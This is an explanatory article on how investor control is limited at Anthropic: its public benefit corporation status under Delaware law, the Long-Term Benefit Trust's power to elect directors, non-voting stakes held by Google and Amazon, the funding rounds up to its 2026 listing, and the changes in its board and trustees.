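# Limits on investor control at Anthropic: the trust, the public-benefit charter and non-voting stakes

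## Background: how owning Anthropic differs from controlling it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Former leaders of OpenAI founded it in 2021, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. By the close of that listing, outside investors had put roughly $250 billion into the company, but most of them received little or no say over how its managers run it.

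Several legal devices separate ownership of Anthropic from control of it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a Delaware for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the directors. Google and Amazon own large non-voting stakes. Since the listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has held a single share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. Investors kept some powers through votes and contracts. OpenAI is also a PBC, and Newsday's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) calls the form's use at companies worth trillions of dollars "uncharted territory". It is unclear whether such limits will hold as the money at stake grows,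 and whether investors pay less for shares that come with them.

### The rights in a share

A share usually combines several rights. The most familiar is a claim on profits, which entitles the holder to a portion of any dividend and a portion of what remains if someone buys the company, or if it closes and pays its debts. Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so its stockholders will mostly profit by selling their shares for more than they paid.

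A share may also carry a vote for directors. Stockholders of a Delaware company elect a board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the issue of new shares and signs off on the largest loans and contracts. A stockholder who dislikes a board decision cannot overturn it but can vote for different directors at the next election. Elections are therefore the main way stockholders control the company, but seats are not always divided in proportion to votes. Where each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, someone with 50.1% of the votes can fill every seat in that election.

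Stockholders also vote on changes to the charter, the founding document that a company files with the state (formally, the certificate of incorporation). The charter sets out the classes of shares, which class elects which directors and, at a public benefit corporation, the public purpose. Under Delaware law, the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. If an amendment would worsen the special rights of one class of shares, that class votes on it separately, even if its shares have no vote on anything else. This is one reason why Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, states that the non-voting stock has no vote "except as otherwise required by law".

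Investors can also gain rights through contracts, separate from those attached to their shares. In private companies, they commonly sign agreements that entitle them to financial information, a place in later funding rounds, or a veto over listed decisions. These agreements bind only those who sign them, and outsiders often cannot read them. In early October 2026, Anthropic's voting agreement, its investors' rights agreement and the agreement behind the trust were all still private, which loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, complained about in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. An investor that also does business with the company can obtain more through contracts. For instance, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

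A company can sell these rights separately, and Anthropic has done so to an unusual degree. Its Class N stock has no vote but the same claim on profits as the Class A stock that the public buys, while the trust's share and the founders' share carry votes and no claim on profits. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares. Together they held 28% of the company's equity, but the trust chooses more directors than the two of them combined.

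### Common stock, preferred stock and convertible notes

Founders and employees of a start-up normally hold common stock, which is paid last. Investors in private funding rounds buy preferred stock, which is paid before common stock if the company winds up or is sold. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for preferred stock that amounts to a tenth of a company. If the company later sells for $300 million, a tenth of the price would be only $30 million, so the investor takes back the original $100 million instead. If it sells for $2 billion, the investor converts the preferred stock into common stock and collects $200 million. Terms vary, but this is the usual pattern. When a company lists on the stock market, its preferred stock generally converts into common stock and loses its priority.

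Companies issue preferred stock in lettered series, starting with Series A, and each series can have its own terms. At Anthropic, only some series carried voting rights. A charter can also reserve board seats for a class of stock, in which case the size of a holding matters less than its type. According to loops, before the listing the common stockholders elected two of Anthropic's seven directors, the voting preferred stockholders elected one, and the other four seats belonged to the trust.

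A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares on agreed terms. Until it converts, its holder is a lender with a right to repayment but no vote. The terms set the price and class of the future shares, so a note can convert into non-voting stock. Amazon's notes converted into shares as Anthropic went public.

Convertible notes can cause a company to record a loss when its value rises. If a $1 billion note converts at $50 a share and the shares rise to $80, the company owes its lender 20 million shares worth $1.6 billion, and it may have to record the extra $600 million as a loss although no cash has left. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of that loss came from the accounting for its convertible notes (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), as the company's rising value increased what it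 owed the noteholders.

### The money, 2021 to 2026

The amounts for the early rounds come from Anthropic (2021) and a later Anthropic notice about the Series C. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) is the source for the first investors. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as leader of the Series B, and the $580 million figure for that round appears in the company's entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The 2023 valuation is uncertain because it comes from unnamed insiders cited in ChainCatcher's *AI startup Anthropic completes $450 million Series C funding* (2023). The $4 billion figure for November 2024 comes from Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), and the Series G valuation comes from Quartz (2026). Anthropic itself published the figures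 for the two largest steps, the Series H and the listing.

| Date and round | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2021, Series A | $124 million | – | Jaan Tallinn (lead), James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt |
| 2022, Series B | $580 million | – | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead), Caroline Ellison, Jaan Tallinn |
| May 2023, Series C | $450 million | $4.1 billion before new money (March 2023) | Spark Capital (lead), Google, Salesforce Ventures, Zoom Ventures |
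| November 2024 | $4 billion | – | Amazon |
| February 2026, Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | – |
| May 2026, Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia (leads) |
| November 2026, public offering | $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion to Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | Public stockholders |
| November 2026, private sale | $26.0 billion | Same price per share | AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC Partners |

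In the public offering, investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. About 24 million of those shares came from existing stockholders, who kept the proceeds. Press reports from the first day of trading gave a lower total, such as the $81 billion in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), because they left out 147 million shares that the banks handling the sale had an option to buy. Even the lower figure was a record. Alongside the offering, seven technology companies bought 313 million Class N shares, also at $83, in a private placement, which is a sale to chosen buyers. The two sales totaled $119.5 billion, of which Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees.

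That is about 950 times the Series A of five and a half years earlier and about 260 times the Series C. The Series H alone was more than 500 times the Series A. Valuations rose on a similar scale, with most of the dollar increase in the final year. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H, Valuation Reaches $965B* put the company at around $18 billion in early 2024. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, put it at $183 billion in December 2025. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, reported that it was worth about $1.49 trillion at the offer price on a "fully diluted" basis, which also counts shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. That is roughly 360 times the 2023 valuation of $4.1 billion.

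The announced sums overlap slightly with money that investors had already promised. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the Series H included $15 billion of earlier commitments from large cloud companies, $5 billion of it from Amazon. According to Zinner, about $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD in the private sale counted towards financing they had already agreed to provide. Mowshowitz used the October prospectus to put the total raised before the listing at $141 billion. The listing brings the total to nearly $260 billion.

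Raising this much money would ordinarily have made the founders lose control, because every new share shrinks the fraction of the company that the old shares represent. Founders who begin with all the stock and sell a fifth of the company in each of five rounds end up with about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). If every share has one vote, they lose their majority in the fourth round. Because Anthropic's price kept rising, it gave up only about 7% of the company for the $65 billion of the Series H and about 8% in the two sales of November 2026, but even small sales add up over many rounds. A company can go on raising money without passing control to investors if it sells shares without votes or reserves board seats for a particular class of shares.

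Anthropic may still have to listen to investors who have no vote, because they can decline to invest again. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, so Anthropic had spent very little of what it had raised. But it has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, with some $70 billion due within twelve months. Newsday judged that Anthropic would probably run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more.

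### Who holds what

Four groups have a stake in the company, a say in it, or both.

Strategic investors also sell to Anthropic, buy from it or compete with it. Google and Amazon are the largest, and the group also includes Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. They hold mainly Class N stock. Five of the seven buyers in the private sale already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts include terms on when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

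Venture capital firms and other financial investors, such as Spark Capital, which led the Series C, want a return and have little or no other business with Anthropic. Later rounds brought in investors with much more money, including the asset managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price and the Singaporean state investors GIC and Temasek. Before the listing, financial investors with voting preferred stock were the only outside investors with their own board seat to fill.

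Anthropic gained public stockholders in November 2026. They hold Class A stock, which carries one vote per share. Stockholders decide ordinary matters, and elect the directors whom the trust does not, in what is called the general vote. In that vote, the founders' share outweighs all the Class A stock combined.

The founders and the trust together hold most of the voting power, and neither bought it. The seven co-founders also own stock worth billions of dollars, separate from their special share, so they gain when the share price rises, while the trustees have no financial stake.

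## Public-benefit status: what directors may do and what stockholders can still enforce

A stockholder who cannot outvote a company's managers may still be able to sue its directors. At Anthropic, the chances of winning depend heavily on the company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware created this form in 2013, in what are now sections 361 to 368 of its General Corporation Law. Ordinary Delaware corporate law applies to a PBC except where those sections differ.

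### The duty to balance

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to increase its long-term value for its stockholders. They may spend money on employees, customers or the public, but only as a means to that end. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must instead balance the stockholders' interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute gives no weights or order of priority for the three.

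Almost anything that helps people other than stockholders, or reduces harm to them, can count as a public benefit. Anthropic's first charter, in 2021, committed it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that later versions replaced that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity", based on charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state. The October 2026 Anthropic prospectus keeps the later wording.

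The change gives directors a firmer basis for accepting a loss now to prevent harm years later. But the purpose is still to build advanced AI, so a board could cite it to justify releasing a model as easily as holding one back. The law firm Cooley warns in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) that a vague or aspirational purpose makes it harder for directors to show whose interests they considered and why.

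### Protection for directors, and a report to stockholders

Under Section 365(b), directors who make a decision involving this balance satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested.

Section 365(c) also limits what a stockholder could win even without that protection. Delaware companies commonly have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither if there was no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. A stockholder who proved such a failure might persuade a court to block the decision, but would usually collect no money from the directors.

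At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The statement must give the objectives, the standards used to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the law does not require anyone outside the company to check them. A PBC's charter or bylaws can require more frequent reports, publication or outside certification.

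Stock market disclosure may be more informative. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) interviews Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor who thinks the pressure to be transparent as a listed company could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure.

### Who can sue

In an ordinary corporation, a stockholder with any number of shares can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, often against its own directors. The online textbook Open Casebook contrasts this with section 367, which sets a minimum holding for PBCs. In a private PBC, the stockholders who sue to enforce the balance must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed one, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. The lower threshold is $2 million for any company worth more than $100 million.

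Before Anthropic's listing, a lawsuit required 2% of the company, worth about $19 billion at investors' $965 billion valuation, so only the largest stockholders, or a coalition of them, could have sued. At the offer price of $83, the threshold is now about 24,100 shares, or roughly 1/750,000 of the company. The listing gave the founders a majority of the general vote, but it also cut the value of the stake needed to sue nearly ten-thousandfold. The threshold in Section 367 is based on shares rather than votes, so holders of non-voting Class N stock, such as Google and Amazon, can sue as well.

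Members of the public cannot sue Anthropic's directors for striking the balance badly. Section 365(b) provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by a Claude model might still have a claim under other laws.

The duty to balance is therefore formally mandatory, but in practice it works mostly as a permission. The board may turn down a profitable course for the public's sake or take it, as long as the decision meets the conditions of section 365(b). Only stockholders can challenge that decision in court, and many of them would prefer the profit. When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it acknowledged that PBC status makes it "legally permissible" for directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. It said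 it had designed the trust to supply that accountability.

### The first ruling

The first court ruling on what PBC directors owe their stockholders came on July 29, 2026. Nathan Cook, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, dismissed a suit over a rescue loan to MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

According to *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (Cook, 2026), MPower ran short of cash in early 2025. Two investment funds holding about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock offered another $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert the old debt into stock, eventually at $2.25 a share, although MPower had sold shares at $15.50 in 2021. Conversion would raise their holding to nearly 85%. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without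 a stockholder vote, even though holders of more than half the stock had objected and asked for one. Investors with nearly 30% of the common stock then sued.

Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they must weigh other interests against the price. He did not decide whether courts should still examine a sale of a PBC more strictly than its everyday decisions, because section 365(b) was enough to end the case.

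The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. Cook wrote that to show it was uninformed, they needed to allege failures concerning the three interests the directors had to balance, but they had complained only about the search for a better deal. He treated the "ordinary, sound judgment" condition as a test for waste, under which a company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave", whereas MPower had received a loan it badly needed.

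Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, read the opinion as denying protection only to directors who were uninformed on all three interests, and Cooley reads it the same way. Taken literally, this reading would protect a board that studied the price carefully but never considered the public. Cooley still advises boards to record how they weighed each interest, because a record that covered only price would leave them exposed.

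Glover and Korn, lawyers at Gibson Dunn, also caution against reading too much into the case. The plaintiffs made damaging concessions, and a higher court could disagree with Cook. Cook also pointed out twice that the plaintiffs never used their right to inspect the company's records before suing. Stockholders who first obtained the minutes and found no trace of any balancing would have a better case.

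### An example: delaying a model at a cost of $5 billion

Suppose a board holds back a finished AI model for six months because tests suggest it could help someone build a biological weapon. The delay costs $5 billion in revenue, which for Anthropic would be about 15% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026. A stockholder with $3 million of stock sues the directors.

In an ordinary corporation, the court would start from the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess directors who acted in good faith, without a conflict and on adequate information. To show that the board was uninformed, the stockholder would have to allege gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law is close to recklessness. The directors would very likely win if they had recorded that an attack using the model could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, because these would hurt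 stockholders too.

The directors would be in more trouble if the minutes showed that they expected the delay to cost stockholders more than it would save them, and chose it anyway to protect the public. The stockholder could then argue that they had knowingly pursued an end that the law does not allow. The directors could reply that most stockholders also own shares in other companies, which an attack would damage, but this would not help them much. In a 2024 case described in Mondaq's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, the Court of Chancery held that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in the company they direct, and need not protect the stockholders' other investments.

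In a PBC, the same frank minutes would be the directors' best defense, because they would show that the board had considered the lost revenue, the people at risk and the company's stated purpose. The delay would not be waste, since the company gave up the revenue in exchange for a lower risk of disaster. The directors' own stock would not create a conflict either. The court would probably dismiss the suit before trial. The stockholder would have a better chance if the board had never looked at the test results, or if a director had a large stake in a competitor that gained from the delay.

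Now suppose the board sees the same results and releases the model on schedule. A stockholder worried about an attack could sue, but section 365(b) would give the directors the same protection. People who feared becoming victims could not bring this kind of suit.

PBC status thus changes the likely result less than one might expect, because the business judgment rule already protects most decisions to delay a product. It matters more when directors openly put the public ahead of stockholders, and when they sell control of the company, a decision in which ordinary corporate law gives them the least freedom.

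### A shield that few stockholders have tested

Lawyers who write about PBCs agree that stockholders have hardly ever enforced the balancing duty. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, found no earlier case law directly on the form, thirteen years after Delaware introduced it. Since Cook dismissed the claims before him, no stockholder appears to have won a ruling yet that directors struck the balance wrongly. This may be partly because few PBCs are listed, and at private ones the 2% threshold keeps small investors from suing. The statute also gives plaintiffs very little basis for a claim.

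One reply is that the form's value lies in protecting directors who want to put the public first, and that it was never mainly a tool for suing them. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in a 2014 article quoted by Cook that one of the law's most important effects was to free directors from having to sell to the highest bidder, so that they could choose the buyer most likely to run the company responsibly. Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. A PBC's board could have turned down the offer, but Twitter's directors, he said, would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run the platform, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

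Simmerman and colleagues likewise see "significant protection and flexibility" for boards that act rationally and without conflicts. Simmerman was one of the outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design its trust, as she, Morley and Berger disclose in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, so she is not a neutral observer. Still, the text of the statute and Cook's ruling both support her reading. But this protection only helps directors who want to use it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

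No PBC has been as large as Anthropic, which is now worth about $1.5 trillion. Earlier listed PBCs include the software developer Veeva Systems, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which Ortutay describes as much smaller. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the balancing duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. The only court ruling on that duty concerned a loan whose final amount was $28 million.

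A company can also give up PBC status. Until 2020, Delaware required a supermajority of stockholders to approve becoming a PBC or ceasing to be one. Now the rules for an ordinary charter amendment apply, so investors who wanted Anthropic to become an ordinary corporation would first need its board to propose the change, and the trust elects most of that board.

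## The trust's special share and the board majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one share of Anthropic's Class T stock. The share has no vote in ordinary stockholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who have four of the seven board seats. The trust owned 1,000 such shares until Anthropic merged them into one in September 2026, as loops noted. This did not change the trust's power, because it is the only holder of Class T stock.

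Investors had notice of a similar arrangement from the first funding round. According to Anthropic's announcement of the trust, the 2021 Series A documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company asked lawyers to look for weaknesses in the design. When the Series C closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave it to a trust instead of a committee. It also added a board seat for the Series C and later investors.

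### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust, wrote that its aim mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's directors must strike much the same balance, so the trustees have no mandate to pursue safety at any cost to investors.

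Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, Delaware law lets the trust agreement name someone else to do it. This agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman worried that this clause gave investors indirect power over the trust. An outsider told him that the clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules, though Stein-Perlman had not verified this. Even if that is right, Morley and colleagues mention only the company and its investors as enforcers, and nobody who could sue on the public's behalf.

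Up to five voting trustees make the trust's decisions. A Delaware trust company also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors. They serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly have to decide whether to keep them. Before making an appointment, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the company has no veto in the lawyers' account.

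Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). A rising share price therefore gives them no direct reason to favor growth, but also no financial reason to work hard at the job, so much depends on who they are. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the choice of five people for this role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

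### Information, notice and what the trust can do with them

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense or effort.

The charter also requires Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he admitted he did not know how much trouble this would cause the company. According to loops, Anthropic must also give notice before it transfers a sufficiently capable AI model.

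The trust's right to notice is weaker than a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but loops, working from the charter, presumed that it would have to stop a transaction through the directors it elects. Both wrote before the trust agreement became public. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and Rijo listed it among the exhibits.

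Suppose Anthropic's management wants to hand its most capable model to another company, and the trustees think this is dangerous. They receive notice, ask for the test results and try to talk management out of it. If that fails, they can ask the Class T directors to vote against the transfer but cannot order them to, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. As a last resort, the trustees can remove the directors who disagree and elect others likely to vote against it. All this has to happen within days, and it only works if the trust's directors can outvote the rest of the board.

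Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It intended the trust to address "extreme events" and long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders have reason to check new models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

### How fundraising brought the majority forward

The trust got its majority in stages. Anthropic's board had five seats in 2023, and the charter gave the trust one of them, then two, then three. Anthropic said it delayed the majority partly to allow time to correct an experimental design. It also thought a young company works best with few people to consult, while a larger one affects more of society and needs more checks.

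Under the charter, the last step would come on 24 May 2027, four years after the Series C, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. Investors could therefore lose the majority of the board sooner if they put in more money.

The Series A, B and C raised only about $1.15 billion in total, so most of the $6 billion had to come from later deals, chiefly with Amazon and Google. The money arrived quickly enough that the trust gained the right to its third seat in late 2024, about two and a half years before the fixed date. Investors without votes thus did much to shift control of the board from the voting investors to the trust.

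### Seats the trust could fill and seats it filled

The trust elected directors much more slowly than it gained the right to. It elected its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. By the end of that year it could elect three of the five directors, but Kreps was still the only one it had chosen. It elected a second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in 2025.

All five seats were then full. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The trust could fill its third seat only if one of them left or the board grew. Anthropic enlarged the board to seven seats, four of which the trust could fill, so nobody had to leave. The trust's share of the seats fell from 60% to 57%.

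In February 2026, Chris Liddell became the sixth director. Anthropic (2026) introduced him as a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who had been deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. The announcement did not state who had appointed him, but loops concluded by elimination that the trust must have. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board within about three months. Anthropic announced that, with his appointment, directors chosen by the trust "now make up a majority of the Board".

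| Date | Seats the trust could fill | Directors it had elected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 1 of 5 | 0 | Anthropic creates the Class T stock |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Kreps joins |
| Late 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 | The $6 billion milestone takes effect |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Hastings joins |
| 13 February 2026 | Rising to 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 | Liddell joins an enlarged board |
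| Between February and May 2026 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | Narasimhan joins and completes the majority |
| May 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 | Kreps resigns |
| 7 October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 | Kreps's seat is still empty |

For well over a year, the trust had a right to a board majority that it did not use. Between early 2024 and February 2026, investors' valuation of the company rose about twentyfold while people chosen by the founders and investors still made up at least half of the board. The majority that the trust eventually gained lasted less than four months before Kreps left. Loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest.

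Anthropic then prepared to go public while the seat was empty. It filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June and amended its charter in September, and the trust had still not replaced Kreps by 7 October. The trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats for at least most of the time the board worked on the listing, including the special share that now gives the founders most of the general vote.

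Anthropic's October prospectus states that the Class T directors will together make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a term that includes vacant seats.

### The chief executive's tie-breaking vote

With six directors, board votes can tie. The charter that loops read lets the chief executive break a tie, but only if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter.

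Suppose the board is deciding whether to release a model. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan oppose the release, and the Amodeis and Razavi support it. If the trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who agreed with its other three directors, the opponents would win by four votes to three. With the seat empty, the vote is tied at three to three, and Dario Amodei decides in favor of the release.

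Without the tie-breaking rule, a tied motion would ordinarily fail, so the trust's three directors could block the release, although they could not pass a motion of their own. The rule removes their power to block. One empty seat is therefore enough to make the trust's majority lose whenever the board divides this way.

The weakness is smaller when the vote concerns the chief executive. If the board voted on whether to dismiss him, he would almost certainly have a conflict and could not break a tie. The trust's directors would win by three to two if he were also barred from casting his ordinary vote, but the motion would probably fail at three to three if he could still cast it.

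The example assumes that directors vote according to who elected them. They may rarely do so, and Anthropic does not publish how its directors vote. Razavi might side with Hastings on a question of risk, and Liddell might side with the Amodeis. The trust can also fix the problem at any time by electing a fourth director. But the board can make ordinary decisions without warning the trust, so the trust might elect a replacement too late to vote on a release.

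### From alignment research to central banking

The trustees have changed almost completely since 2023. The first five were:

- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and the trust's chair
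- Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, an organization of the effective altruism movement

Christiano was the only one of them who was a technical AI safety researcher by profession. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The trust replaced neither in 2024, so it had three trustees to choose directors when it gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

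Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, became the next trustee in 2025. Anthropic said it chose him because AI capabilities and geopolitical risks increasingly overlap. In January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined as Bahl and Robinson left. His background was in law, but he knew AI policy well from helping lead California's working group on advanced AI models. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, followed in July. Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies.

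In August, Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He had been a trustee for about seven months. No public evidence suggests that the prospect of a job affected anything he did on the trust. Still, the move is awkward because trustees are supposed to be independent of management, and a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even if they own no shares in it.

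Stubbs, who joined in October, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He is also a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology, and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce research done with AI. His arrival brought the trust to four members, with Shah the only one left from 2023. The trust appears not to have had all five trustees at any time since Matheny left.

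The October prospectus describes the trust as having expertise "in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety, although Shah has had more than three years on the trust to learn about it. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

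The trustees' main task is to pick directors and judge their performance, and experience running or overseeing large institutions may help more with this than experience researching neural networks. Trustees can also ask specialists for advice. But someone has to notice when management's account of a model's risks is incomplete, which is harder for people who depend on management to explain the subject.

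According to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report published by KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he knows how a company tests a dangerous product under strict regulation. Neither man has a background in AI safety research.

### The dispute over how the trust has used its power

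Critics doubted the trust before it had elected anyone. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* asked whether stockholders could override it, since Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of them could change the trust without the trustees' consent. By 2024, critics were also complaining that the trustees were doing too little. Stein-Perlman found it "pretty concerning" that they had not replaced Matheny or Christiano.

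The fullest public exchange took place on an online forum in late 2025, when the trust had chosen two of the five directors. One critic accepted that the trust had strong legal power but saw little sign that the trustees were using it, and thought Anthropic's leaders probably had as much influence over board appointments as the trustees did. The critic also objected that the appointments had come late, that the new directors knew too little about AI safety, and that neither they nor the trustees worked full-time in their roles.

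An Anthropic employee replied that influence is very different from formal control, which belongs to the trust. The trustees were not required to fill each seat as soon as they could, and a few months is a reasonable time to find the right person. The employee had sat on nonprofit boards for about a decade and thought most of the critics did not understand how such boards normally work. Another participant added that a board can keep a list of emergency appointees while it waits for a better candidate to resolve a conflict of interest.

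These replies answer part of the complaint. An empty seat is poor evidence of neglect if the trustees can fill it quickly, and outsiders cannot see whether they have a list of candidates. But the wait for a majority lasted well over a year, and Kreps's seat then stood empty for more than four months while the company prepared its stock market listing. The critic replied that the standards for normal boards are too low. Most boards meet occasionally and rely on what managers tell them, which might be adequate for a software company but not for one whose leaders think its product could cause a catastrophe.

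The employee also gave the most specific account available of what the trust does between appointments. Anthropic consults the trustees about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models, but the board has the final say. Before releasing a model, Anthropic also sends the trustees its reports on the model's capabilities and the safeguards against misuse. The employee called the trust a backstop and said its role was not to manage the company day to day. Anthropic (2026) also lists advising the board and leadership among the trust's functions, and says the trust supplies a closing commentary to the company's annual public benefit report.

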